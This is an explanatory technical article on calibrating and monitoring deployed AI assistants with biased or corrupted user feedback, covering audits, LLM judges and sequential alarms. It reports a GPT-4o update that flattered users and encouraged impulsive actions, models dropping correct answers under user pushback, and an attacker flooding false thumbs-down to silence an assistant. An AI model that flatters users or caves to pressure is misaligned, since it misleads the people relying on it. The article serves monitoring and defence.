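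Corbin and colleagues simulated a similar loop with real hospital records. Their models predicted the results of three laboratory tests, and an alert advised doctors not to order a test when the model was confident of the result. If doctors followed the advice, the hospital never learned the results that were easiest for the model to predict. The models then appeared up to 20% worse than they were at telling abnormal results from normal ones, which might lead a hospital to abandon a working system. A help assistant could instead appear better than it is, if users stop looking for errors in its confident answers.

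Confident errors can stay hidden for a long time if users rarely check confident answers. Suppose the company has removed single sign-on from a plan, and the assistant still recommends that plan 200 times a month with a displayed confidence of 0.95. If users report 0.5% of these errors, the operator can expect one complaint a month on average, and none in more than a third of months. Approvals of other answers at 0.95 far outnumber the complaints, so the score hardly changes. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only suspicious results may miss the errors that are hard to spot.

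Users may never give a verdict on some errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the standard corrections for selection bias, including inverse probability weighting, assume that every kind of case has some chance of a label. That assumption fails in bail decisions because some defendants, such as people arrested for murder in New Hampshire, may be ineligible for release. It also fails for wrong answers that no user doubts, because dividing by the chance of a verdict can't recover errors missing from the records.

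## What happens when the verdicts themselves are wrong?

User verdicts can also be wrong. A customer may misread the pricing page and click thumbs-down on a correct answer. Another may click thumbs-up because the answer was friendly or confirmed what they already believed. A competitor could reject every answer to make the assistant useless. The update rule receives only the click, not the reason for it, and uses every click as evidence about correctness.

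### How often people accept wrong answers

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. An assistant recommended a plan for each decision, and two of the three plans broke a requirement displayed next to them. The assistant first asked half the participants two questions about their preferences.

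| | No questions first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flawed plans in which the person named the flaw | 38% | 30% |
| Average time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The difference in how often people named the flaw was not statistically significant. People who answered questions first were more satisfied with the assistant, although they accepted more of its mistakes. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of perceived accuracy because some rejections of correct plans reflected taste. People also accepted the flawed part of a plan in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the flaw.

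Factual errors may be even harder for users to catch than broken requirements, because users have to consult a source. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error.

People also judge answers more accurately on some tasks than on others. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked people to check older models' answers to five kinds of task. Participants seldom mistook wrong answers for right ones on easy additions and many anagrams, which are simple to verify, but they were this reliable in few other areas. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found that lay people rated less accurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Physicians had sorted the AI answers by accuracy, and the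 less accurate group included some they considered possibly correct.

Users' complaints still contain information that a model lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller one fixed 53% with it and 26% without. These tests used only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which were 47.9% of the total. Others were personal, such as asking for a vegan version after requesting a pasta recipe. A recalibrator that counted such a request as an error would lower its confidence in a good answer.

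Language models used as judges make mistakes too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also planted errors in answers and examined cases where only the revision that used feedback had fixed the error. A strong judge model preferred that revision in 80.9% of cases when the smaller model wrote it, but in only 54.6% when the larger one did. In another test, a judge was less accurate on errors it had failed to fix without feedback, so a model may be a poor judge of its own mistakes.

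### When users reward tone or agreement

Friendliness can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people's odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis as when it was neutral, though the effect on their accuracy was inconclusive. People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, so their approval is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

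OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT‑4o update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.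 Neither account quantifies how much the thumbs data contributed.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but trials with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI released the model. Those trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as the training signal did, so they could have had the same bias.

In this episode, training on user feedback changed the model's weights. A recalibrator leaves the weights alone, so it can't make the model flatter users, but flattery can still distort its confidence estimates. Suppose a new model version is no more accurate than the old one, but users approve 90% of its answers instead of 80%. A calibrator that learns from those approvals would raise its confidence, and a threshold for showing answers would fall.

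### How flipped verdicts move a threshold

The effect on a threshold depends on two rates. Let p be the chance that a user calls a right answer wrong, and q the chance that a user calls a wrong answer right. Assume for now that every answer shown gets a verdict, which sets aside the question of which answers users choose to judge. If a share e of the answers shown are wrong, the recorded error rate is

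$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-q).$$

With quantile tracking, the threshold settles where this equals the target, alpha. Solving for e gives the true error rate:

$$e = \frac{\alpha - p}{1 - p - q}.$$

The table shows the result for a 10% target.

| Right answers called wrong (p) | Wrong answers called right (q) | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 45% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% | 16.7% |
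| 12% | 20% | No threshold meets the target |

In the second row, 67 of every 1,000 answers shown are wrong, and users report 53 of them. Users also report 47 of the 933 right answers as wrong, which brings the recorded total to 100. The assistant is therefore more cautious than the operator intended. In the fourth row, users miss half of the wrong answers, so the threshold settles too low.

At a 10% target, right answers outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so false complaints have a large effect. False complaints and false approvals cancel out only when q is nine times p, as in the third row. If p is higher than the target, users report errors at a rate above the target even when every answer is right. The threshold then rises until the assistant withholds everything, and no further verdicts arrive to bring it back down.

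The formula assumes that p and q don't change when the threshold moves, and that p + q is below 1. If p + q were above 1, users would be more likely to reject a right answer than a wrong one, and the threshold would move in the wrong direction.

Some measured rates of wrong verdicts are high enough to make a threshold fail. Without questions first, participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues rejected 39% of the correct plans. If each rejection counted as an error report, a system with a 10% error target would withhold every plan. An operator could instead count only messages that name a specific flaw, but users named just 38% of the flaws, so the true error rate would settle at 26% even if there were no false alarms. With questions first, it would settle at 33%.

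Automatic judges can cause the same problem. The model that judged answers in the ExAUL experiments disagreed with people on 8.3% of responses to Natural Questions. If a judge erred at that rate on both right and wrong answers, quantile tracking would settle at a true error rate of 2.0% when the target was 10%, and would withhold every answer when the target was 5%.

Flipped verdicts compress the range of confidences a calibrator learns. If 5% of right answers are marked wrong (p) and 20% of wrong answers are marked right (q), answers that are right 90% of the time appear to be right 87.5% of the time, and those that are right 20% of the time appear to be right 35% of the time. Even an answer that is certain to be wrong would get a confidence of about 0.20.

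An attacker can exploit the same arithmetic. Suppose an assistant with a target error rate of 10% gets 500 accurate verdicts a day. An attacker who adds 56 false thumbs-down a day supplies just over 10% of all verdicts, which is enough to make the assistant withhold everything. Loosening the threshold is harder, because the attacker would have to add 500 false thumbs-up a day to double the true error rate to 20%.

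### Updating when some verdicts are false

In *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) study what happens to prediction sets when some verdicts are flipped. Their general result makes no assumption about who flips the verdicts or why. Let F be the number of successes reported as misses and M the number of misses reported as successes. If scores lie between 0 and B, the gap between the actual miss rate and the target under quantile tracking is at most

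$$\frac{B+\eta}{\eta T} + \frac{|F-M|}{T} + \frac{\max\{\alpha M,\ (1-\alpha)F\}}{T}.$$

The first term is the usual bound for accurate verdicts. The second reflects any imbalance between the two kinds of flip. The third is there because false reports can push the threshold far outside the range of possible scores. With accurate verdicts, a threshold above every score soon comes back down, but a false report of a miss pushes it up further.

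Suppose 10,000 verdicts include 450 successes reported as misses and 50 misses reported as successes. With B = 1, a step size of 0.05 and a 10% target, the bound is 0.083, compared with 0.002 if all verdicts are accurate. If these errors continue at the same rates, more rounds will not bring the bound close to zero.

Wang and colleagues remove the third term by filtering out impossible verdicts. Scores can't exceed 1, so if the threshold is 1.03, the set contains every subscription plan. If a customer then reports that the right plan is missing, the rule ignores the report and lowers the threshold as it would after a success. If the threshold is below zero, the set is empty, so the rule records a miss whatever the customer reports. In the example, filtering lowers the bound to at most 0.047.

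Filtering requires the largest set to always contain a correct answer, but a set built from a few sampled answers may not. The rule also accepts every verdict while the threshold is between 0 and 1. If users report more than 10% of successes as misses, the threshold keeps returning to the top of that range, and the sets stay nearly full.

Another method, active compensation, estimates how often verdicts are flipped and corrects for it. It reserves some rounds as probes, in which it shows either every candidate or none, so the true outcome is known in advance and a verdict that contradicts it must be false. With a target miss rate of 10% and 50 probes, it shows every candidate in 45 and none in five, which keeps the miss rate during probing at 10%.

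If the estimated flip rate is f, the method increases every later movement of the threshold by

$$\eta \cdot \frac{f}{1-2f}.$$

With a step size of 0.05 and a flip rate of 10%, a reported miss raises the threshold by 0.051 instead of 0.045, and a reported success lowers it by 0.011 instead of 0.005. These changes cancel out on average when 18% of verdicts report a miss. This is the right share because, at a true miss rate of 10%, 9% of verdicts report a miss correctly and another 9% report one falsely.

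This correction assumes that both kinds of flip are equally common. If they are not, it can move the miss rate further from the target. With p at 5% and q at 20%, the probes would give an average flip rate of 6.5%, because most probes show every candidate. The threshold would then settle at a true miss rate of 13.6%, which is further from the 10% target than the 6.7% reached without the correction. Estimating the two rates separately would avoid this, but five empty sets are too few to estimate q well.

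The probes may also be unrepresentative. A customer can easily tell that an empty list is wrong, but may not recognize a plausible false answer. The probes would then underestimate how often users approve wrong answers.

Flips can also come in runs, as when a broken test suite rejects correct programs for an afternoon. Here, the method probes at the start of each block of rounds and assumes that verdicts stay accurate, or stay flipped, until the next probe. If at most five rounds in every block of 100 differ from the first in whether the verdict is flipped, the bound approaches 0.05 on a long stream, compared with 0.95 for filtering alone, which guarantees almost nothing. But an attacker who knows the schedule could answer the probes honestly and give false verdicts between them.

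Wang and colleagues tested the methods on 10,000 images from 100 categories, with simulated flips. When flips were common, ordinary updating produced sets that contained almost every category. Filtering made the sets smaller, but coverage was still well above the 90% target. Active compensation with 50 probes kept coverage close to the target and did almost as well as a version given the true flip rate. The simulated flips were equally likely in both directions, as the correction assumes.

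In a second test, the system predicted how highly people would rate photographs. The verdicts switched between accurate and flipped every 200 rounds on average, and half were flipped overall. Frequent probes kept coverage near the target but made the sets larger, because most probes showed every possible rating. With rare probes, the estimates went out of date and the sets also grew.

### Pushback during a conversation

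A user who disputes an answer can also affect the model's next reply. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and then challenged their answers. The challenges ranged from "Are you certain about that?" to insults and suggestions of a different answer. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, with confidence based on the probability the model gave to its own words. SciQ contains science exam questions.

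| Questions | First answer | After pushback | After pushback, with MTCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.4 | 26.4 | 2.3 |
| SciQ | 7.3 | 21.6 | 6.4 |
| Natural Questions | 24.1 | 35.0 | 6.1 |

Llama became more overconfident after pushback, and it abandoned correct answers far more often than it corrected wrong ones. In 23.7% of the cases where its confidence rose, its answer had changed from right to wrong. Ordinary Platt scaling did not solve the problem, as its expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA after pushback was also 26.4.

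MTCal is a small network that estimates confidence from a language model's internal activity. Zhang and colleagues trained it to match the accuracy of similar answers at the same point in a conversation. It worked nearly as well on question sets it had not trained on, but it needs access to the model's internals, which suppliers of closed models don't provide. It also learned only from labeled conversations before deployment and did not update afterwards.

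The challenges in the pushback tests came whether or not the first answer was right, so they were less informative than real complaints. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that most negative feedback follows an unsatisfying answer, and the complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected helped models fix mistakes. The tested models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

A false verdict that reaches a recalibrator changes the calibrator or threshold for later users, and the effect lasts until later verdicts outweigh it. Pushback affects only the current conversation, where it changes the text the model reads and therefore its next answer and raw confidence.

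A mistaken user can talk the model into a wrong answer and then approve it. Suppose the assistant correctly says that single sign-on comes with the Business plan, but a customer insists that it comes with the Team plan. The model gives in, the customer clicks thumbs-up, and the recalibrator records the wrong answer as a success. If the system instead attaches the thumbs-up to the first answer, the record happens to be correct, but the model's later mistake goes unnoticed. An operator should therefore store which answer each verdict refers to, and calibrate answers given after pushback separately from first answers.

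## How can biased feedback be corrected, and how can an operator tell whether it worked?

Corrections for biased feedback differ in how much they assume about the users who give it. Weak assumptions leave a wide range of possible error rates, which stronger assumptions narrow to a precise figure that may be wrong.

### Bounds on the true error rate

Suppose users judge 200 of an assistant's 10,000 answers (2%) and find 20 of those (10%) wrong, and assume for now that every verdict is accurate. As in the earlier example with prediction sets, the unjudged answers could all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 98.2%. Statisticians call this partial identification, which *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) defines as deriving bounds when assumptions can't identify an exact value. The range is as wide as the share of unjudged answers,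 so doubling the number of verdicts would narrow it by only two percentage points.

Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on how strongly checking depends on correctness. The selection formula from the section on who checks gives the recorded odds of an error as the true odds multiplied by the checking rate for wrong answers divided by the rate for correct ones. The recorded odds here are 1 to 9. If wrong answers are between one-fifth and five times as likely as correct ones to get a verdict, the true odds lie between 1 to 45 and 5 to 9.

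| Largest ratio between the checking rates | Range for the true error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 5.3% to 18% |
| 5 | 2.2% to 36% |
| 10 | 1.1% to 53% |

These ranges leave out sampling error, which is about four percentage points either way for a recorded rate of 10% from 200 verdicts. More verdicts reduce that error but don't narrow the ranges in the table.

An operator can also start from the highest acceptable error rate and work out how biased the feedback would have to be for the assistant to exceed it. If the limit is 20%, correct answers would have to be more than 2.25 times as likely as wrong ones to get a verdict. If the operator is certain that wrong answers are at least as likely as correct ones to get a verdict, the true error rate can't be above 10%.

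The ratio is hard to choose. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) suggests limiting the unmeasured influence to a multiple of a measured one. An operator might find that the checking rate varies threefold between topics, and assume that unrecorded reasons change it by no more than that. The range would then be 3.6% to 25%. The operator can't confirm this assumption from the data, but other people can see it and dispute it.

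### Estimating who checks

Inverse probability weighting gives a single estimate instead of a range, but it requires the probability that each answer receives a verdict. When users choose which answers to check, the operator has to estimate those probabilities from recorded facts such as the topic.

Suppose half of 10,000 answers are about billing and half are technical. Users judge 100 billing answers (2%) and find 5 wrong. They judge 500 technical answers (10%) and find 125 wrong. The recorded error rate is 130/600, or 21.7%. Weighting turns the 5 billing errors into 250 and the 125 technical errors into 1,250, for an estimated 1,500 errors in 10,000 answers, or 15%.

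Doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts each answer's chance of being wrong. With N answers, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i + \frac{r_i}{\pi_i}\,(\text{err}_i - m_i)\right],$$

where $m_i$ is the predicted chance that answer i is wrong, $\pi_i$ is its estimated chance of a verdict, $r_i$ is 1 if it got one and 0 otherwise, and $\text{err}_i$ is 1 if the answer is wrong.

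Say the model predicts an 8% error rate for billing answers and 20% for technical ones. The calculation has three steps.

1. Add up the predictions for all 10,000 answers, which gives 400 + 1,000 = 1,400 errors.
2. Compare the predictions with the verdicts. The model expected 8 errors among the judged billing answers and users found 5, a difference of −3. It expected 100 among the technical ones and users found 125, a difference of +25.
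3. Divide each difference by the chance of a verdict, which gives −150 and +250, and add both to the total. The result is 1,500 errors, or 15%.

The method is called doubly robust because only one of its two parts has to be right. If the predictions are right, the differences average to zero, so wrong checking probabilities do no harm. If the checking probabilities are right, the last step corrects the errors in the predictions. If both are wrong, the estimate is biased. In this example, using a 6% checking rate for both topics would give 17.7%.

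Weighting and a model trained on user verdicts both fail when users' decisions to judge an answer depend on something the operator hasn't recorded. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and users judge 10% of the wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones. The records then contain 100 wrong answers and 180 correct ones, an error rate of 36% instead of the true 10%. If no recorded fact separates wrong answers from correct ones, the estimated chance of a verdict is 2.8% for every answer, so weighting leaves the 36% unchanged. A model trained on the same verdicts also predicts 36%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) explains that removing the bias requires adjusting for unrecorded factors as well as recorded ones, which is impossible without further information.

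In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) show how large the remaining error can be by simulating thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on language-model answers. They took 10,232 answers from a public dataset, sorted them into 18 topics, and counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. Response rates varied by topic, and simulated users were up to ten times as likely to respond to a bad answer as to a good one.

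| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| True value | 62.5% |
| Raw feedback | 26.2% |
| Weighting by each topic's feedback rate | 37.9% |
| Bayesian model with assumed response rates | 54.8% |

The last method assumed that about 7% of users respond after a good answer, that users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond after a bad one, and that both figures vary by topic. Its 95% interval ran from 37.6% to 72.0%. The interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions with new random feedback. Bayesian models without these assumptions missed the true value by 22 to 33 points.

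They missed because the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down can't determine three unknowns: the share of good answers, the response rate of satisfied users and that of dissatisfied users. If 1,000 answers get 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, it could be that 90% are good, 2.2% of satisfied users respond and 30% of dissatisfied users do. It could also be that 40% are good and 5% of both groups respond. A feedback channel shows only the counts, although Morandi and Viswanathan argue that operators can get the response rates from any channel. Their assumed 7% also equals the average rate in the simulation, which favors their method. When the simulated users had no tendency to complain, the method was off by 12.5 points and raw feedback by 2.5.

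Asking a random group of users for feedback can supply some of the missing information. Chen, Li and Mao study cases such as bail, where defendants are assigned to stricter or more lenient judges roughly at random. An operator could create similar variation by showing a prominent request for feedback to randomly chosen users. Suppose the request raises the share of answers that users judge from 2% to 40%, and the error rate among judged answers from 10% to 15%. Judged errors then make up 6% of all answers in that group. The other 60% of answers, which nobody judged, could be all right or all wrong, so the true error rate is between 6% and 66%. Because the group was chosen at random, the same range applies to all users.

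The formula in their paper would also give an exact figure here. The request raises the share of answers judged wrong by 5.8 percentage points and the share that receive any verdict by 38 points, and 5.8/38 is 15.3%. This equals the true error rate only if the request raises the chance of a verdict equally for right and wrong answers. Chen, Li and Mao consider the general version of this condition too strong for many applications, and they derive bounds for cases where it fails.

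### Random audits

An audit avoids these assumptions because the operator has an expert judge randomly chosen answers, so users' habits don't affect the sample. The audit can also include answers that the system withheld, without showing them to users, so it can reveal that a threshold is too strict.

For a true error rate e and a margin of d either way, with 95% confidence, the number of audits needed is

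$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, e(1-e)}{d^2}.$$

To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, an operator needs to audit about 864 answers (3.84 × 0.09/0.0004). A margin of 1 point requires about 3,460. These numbers hardly depend on how many answers the system gives. For an assistant that answers 300,000 questions a month, a monthly estimate with the 2-point margin would mean auditing about 0.3% of answers. At five minutes per answer, that would take an expert 72 hours a month.

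Experts have to judge every answer in the sample, because skipping the hard ones brings back selection bias. If they can't decide on 43 of 864 answers, the operator can count those first as all correct and then as all incorrect, which widens the range by five percentage points. Experts also make mistakes, so the flip-rate formula from the previous section applies to their judgments.

Corbin and colleagues tested deliberate randomness by simulating a system that withholds 5% of the laboratory-test alerts described earlier at random, so that doctors order those tests as usual. They gave each of the resulting test results a weight of 20 to represent the tests that the alerts prevented. The weighted estimates matched the models' actual performance on average, but became noisier as the share of withheld alerts fell.

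Dividing the sample by confidence saves some work. Suppose 80% of answers have high confidence and a 5% error rate, and the rest have low confidence and a 30% error rate. The overall error rate is 10%. Sampling both groups in proportion to their size reduces the 864 audits to 768. The best split, with 446 high-confidence answers and 234 low-confidence ones, reduces the total to 680. That split gives low-confidence answers a higher chance of selection, so the operator must give each one less weight when estimating the overall error rate.

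Dividing the sample by topic matters more, because a simple random sample includes few questions on rare topics. A topic with 1% of the questions would get about nine of the 864 audits. Estimating its error rate to within 5 points takes about 138 audits if the rate is 10%, and doing this for 20 topics takes almost 2,800. An operator with a smaller budget could reserve separate samples for the topics where errors do the most harm.

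### Combining a model judge with audits

A language model can judge every answer cheaply, but it makes systematic mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small expert audit to measure these mistakes and correct the overall estimate. Suppose the model marks 16% of all answers as wrong. In a random sample, it marks 17% as wrong and experts mark 11%. The model's rate is therefore about 6 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 10%.

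*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the judge is, as long as the audited answers are a random sample. Users' clicks can't replace the audit because they would bring back the selection bias.

The gain in precision depends on the judge. A refined version, PPI++, weights the judge's contribution to make the estimate as precise as possible. The variance formulas give the audit sizes below for the same 2-point margin. The table assumes that the judge labels a very large number of answers and makes mistakes equally often on right and wrong ones.

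| Judge's mistakes | Audits with the plain correction | Audits with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 864 | 864 |
| 2% | 190 | 165 |
| 8.3% | 755 | 474 |
| 30% | 2,328 | 809 |

The 8.3% row matches the rate at which the judge in the ExAUL experiments disagreed with people on Natural Questions. With the plain correction, such a judge hardly reduces the number of audits, because its false alarms are almost as common as real errors. With the best weight, about 0.54, it cuts the number by almost half. If the judge is wrong 30% of the time, the plain correction is worse than using no judge.

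The operator has to estimate the best weight from the audit, and that estimate is unreliable when the audit is tiny. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that prediction-powered inference can do worse than expert labels alone when there are very few labels. Its software therefore reports no judge-based statistics when there are fewer than 15 labels.

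The method also works for more complex measures. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search results, where experts label single documents but the quality score covers a whole results page.

Another correction estimates how often the judge errs on correct answers and on incorrect ones, then inverts the flip-rate formula. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that reusing these estimates after the model changes, to avoid a new audit, can make the worse of two models appear better.

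Suppose the old model is wrong 10% of the time, and the judge flags 80% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. The new model is wrong 15% of the time, but its errors are more persuasive, so the judge flags only half of them. The judge then flags 12.5% of the old model's answers and 11.75% of the new model's. Correcting with the old model's flag rates gives the new model an estimated error rate of (11.75 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 9%. The operator would conclude that the new model is slightly better, although it makes 50% more errors.

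Fiedler measures a judge's quality as the share of wrong answers it flags minus the share of right answers it flags. A perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On hard biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Sharing corrections between the two models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. On mathematics questions, the judge's scores were higher and differed less between models, and the estimates were more reliable. An operator who changes models therefore needs to audit the new model's answers before trusting the judge.

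### Why training feedback can't grade the result

A recalibrator can appear well calibrated on the verdicts that trained it even when it has made the scores worse. In the earlier example, where users judge wrong answers five times as often as correct ones, a recalibrator would lower accurate scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.64 and 0.23. Its expected calibration error (ECE) would be close to zero on further verdicts from the same users but about 0.31 on a random audit, even though the uncorrected scores had no calibration error.

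An operator can randomly split audited answers into two groups, one for updating the calibrator and one for grading it. The grading group should never affect the calibrator or the threshold. Scoring each answer before the user's verdict arrives stops the calibrator from fitting that verdict in advance, but it doesn't remove the users' bias.

The recorded error rate is an even poorer test of adaptive conformal inference (ACI), because ACI keeps that rate at the target even while the prediction sets grow or the system abstains more often. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* points out that online conformal methods in general readjust through a harmful change, so their own output doesn't reveal it. The operator should also track set sizes and the share of questions answered.

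### Alarms that stay valid under constant watching

An operator will want to check audits every day as they arrive. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is used, applying it separately to each day's audits for 30 days gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm.

Betting provides a test that stays valid however often someone looks. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, before each verdict, that the error rate is above a limit b. The gambler's wealth E changes by the rule

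$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,[1 + \lambda_t(\text{err}_t - b)],$$

where $\lambda_t$ sets the size of the bet. With a limit of 10% and λ = 1, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 10% of answers are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false.

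Five errors in a row would trigger the alarm, since 1.9⁵ is about 25. If the error rate rises to 20%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 70 verdicts. If it rises only to 12%, the wealth shrinks over time with bets of this size. Bets about a fifth as large would bring it to 20 after roughly 1,400 verdicts, or 140,000 rounds if the operator audits 1% of answers. Practical versions therefore adjust the bet to past results.

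Monitors differ in what they test. A conformal test martingale tests whether scores still arrive in random order. If nothing has changed, a new score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores so far, so a run of high ranks raises the martingale's value, which is evidence of a change. But scores can change without causing more errors. In simulations of three such harmless changes, *Certified Adaptive Refresh* found that this monitor raised an alarm in 14% to 97% of streams, while a monitor that based its test on misses did so in 0.3%.

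In 2022, Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced a sequential risk monitor that tracks the average error rate since launch. It calculates a lower confidence limit for this average, which remains valid however often it is checked. The monitor raises an alarm when that limit exceeds the upper confidence limit for the original error rate plus a tolerance. Because the average includes every round since launch, it reacts slowly to late changes. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 1,000 rounds, the average takes another 1,000 rounds to reach 15%.

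*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up with a model judge. At each step, the monitor gets one true label and 15 answers that only the judge has labeled. It was tested on a small question-answering model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when it used true labels alone. With a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, it raised the alarm at step 450. These tests allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, so an operator who wants 5% would have to wait longer.

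*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) runs a separate betting test for each possible threshold and marks a threshold as unreliable if its risk exceeds the acceptable level. This shows the operator which stricter thresholds are still usable.

### Anytime-FC-RAG: monitoring across repeated updates

Updates complicate monitoring, because a guarantee for the old threshold doesn't cover the new one. If an operator certifies 100 successive versions, each with a 5% chance of a wrong certificate, at least one certificate is almost sure to be wrong. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* addresses this problem with Anytime-FC-RAG, a method for monitoring systems that retrieve documents from several separate collections and return a set of candidate answers.

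The operator follows three rules. They choose the new version before collecting fresh labeled questions to calibrate it. They count every attempt at a certificate, even a discarded one, against a total error budget. They fix the threshold, the permitted miss rate and the bet before each question arrives.

The gambler's wealth carries over from one version to the next. If the operator splits a 5% error budget equally between the certificates and the bets, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/0.025, or 40. The chance of ever having a false alarm then stays below 5%, however many updates the operator makes.

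In tests with a small Qwen model on MMLU-Pro, the alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 streams with a harmful change, and in none of the 222 with a harmless change or no change. Another test replaced the model with a smaller one. Calibrating the new model on fresh questions kept its miss rate at 9.9%, below the 10% target, while calibrating it on the old model's scores resulted in a miss rate of 16.4%.

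In simulations with an update every 100 questions and a miss rate 4 points above the permitted level, the method detected the problem in 99.9% of streams when it kept its wealth through updates. It detected the problem in less than 5% when it restarted the bets after every update and divided the budget among the restarts.

The permitted miss rate is higher than the target because a certificate must allow for random variation in the calibration sample. In the model-swap test, with 100 calibration questions and a 10% target, the permitted rate was 17.5%, so a rise from 10% to 15% would not trigger the alarm. With 1,000 questions, the permitted rate started at 12.1% and grew to 15.0% over 100 updates.

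The method works with random audits, since the gambler can skip questions chosen in advance to go unlabeled. It works poorly with ACI, because each time the threshold moved, it would need a new certificate unless an existing one covered it. An operator who uses ACI can instead bet against a fixed limit on the chance of a miss, such as 15%. An alarm is then evidence that the chance of a miss exceeded 15% in at least some rounds, however the threshold moved.

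### SHIFT-JEV: accepting an update only if it helps

An alarm doesn't show that a new setting is better than the old one. *SHIFT-JEV* (October 2026) adds a test of whether it is. The paper covers models that choose among fixed options, and its updates go further than recalibration because they retrain a small add-on to the model's weights. The same test would work for a calibrator or threshold.

The system compares the updated and current models on 80 labeled questions that it kept out of training. It ignores questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If the update wins 12 of the remaining questions and loses 5, it passes, because a result at least that good would occur by chance 7% of the time, which is below the 10% limit. With 11 wins and 6 losses, the probability rises to 17% and the update fails. The update also fails if accuracy on older questions falls by more than five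 points. If no version of the update passes, the system restores the current model.

In all three runs on Qwen3-0.6B, the test rejected an update trained on data with no change and accepted three useful updates, which had gains of 11 to 33 points. Final accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 69.3% when the system accepted every update. An earlier test checked whether the model had become worse rather than whether the update improved it. It missed one of the useful updates in every run, and final accuracy was 65.9%.

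On the larger Qwen3-4B, 80 questions were too few for the test to accept a helpful update. An update for financial news raised accuracy by 2.5 to 7.5 points, but the test rejected it in all three runs. The model ended at 65.9% accuracy on that topic, while methods that accepted the update reached 69% to 73%. If an update corrects 10% of answers and turns another 5% from right to wrong, the test needs about 390 questions to accept it 90% of the time.

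### Refit, roll back or abstain?

The quickest response to an alarm with an unknown cause is to abstain more often. SHIFT-JEV switches to a stricter threshold as soon as its detectors find a change. On general-knowledge questions, this cut the share of streams with more than 10% errors from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On a set of customer requests, some of which fitted none of the options, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model. The stricter threshold reduced the number of answers there without making the remaining ones safer.

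A stricter threshold helps only if high-scoring answers are still more reliable than low-scoring ones. The operator can check this by auditing a small sample of each group. On two tasks with many options, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. In such a case, the operator should send the whole topic to human agents.

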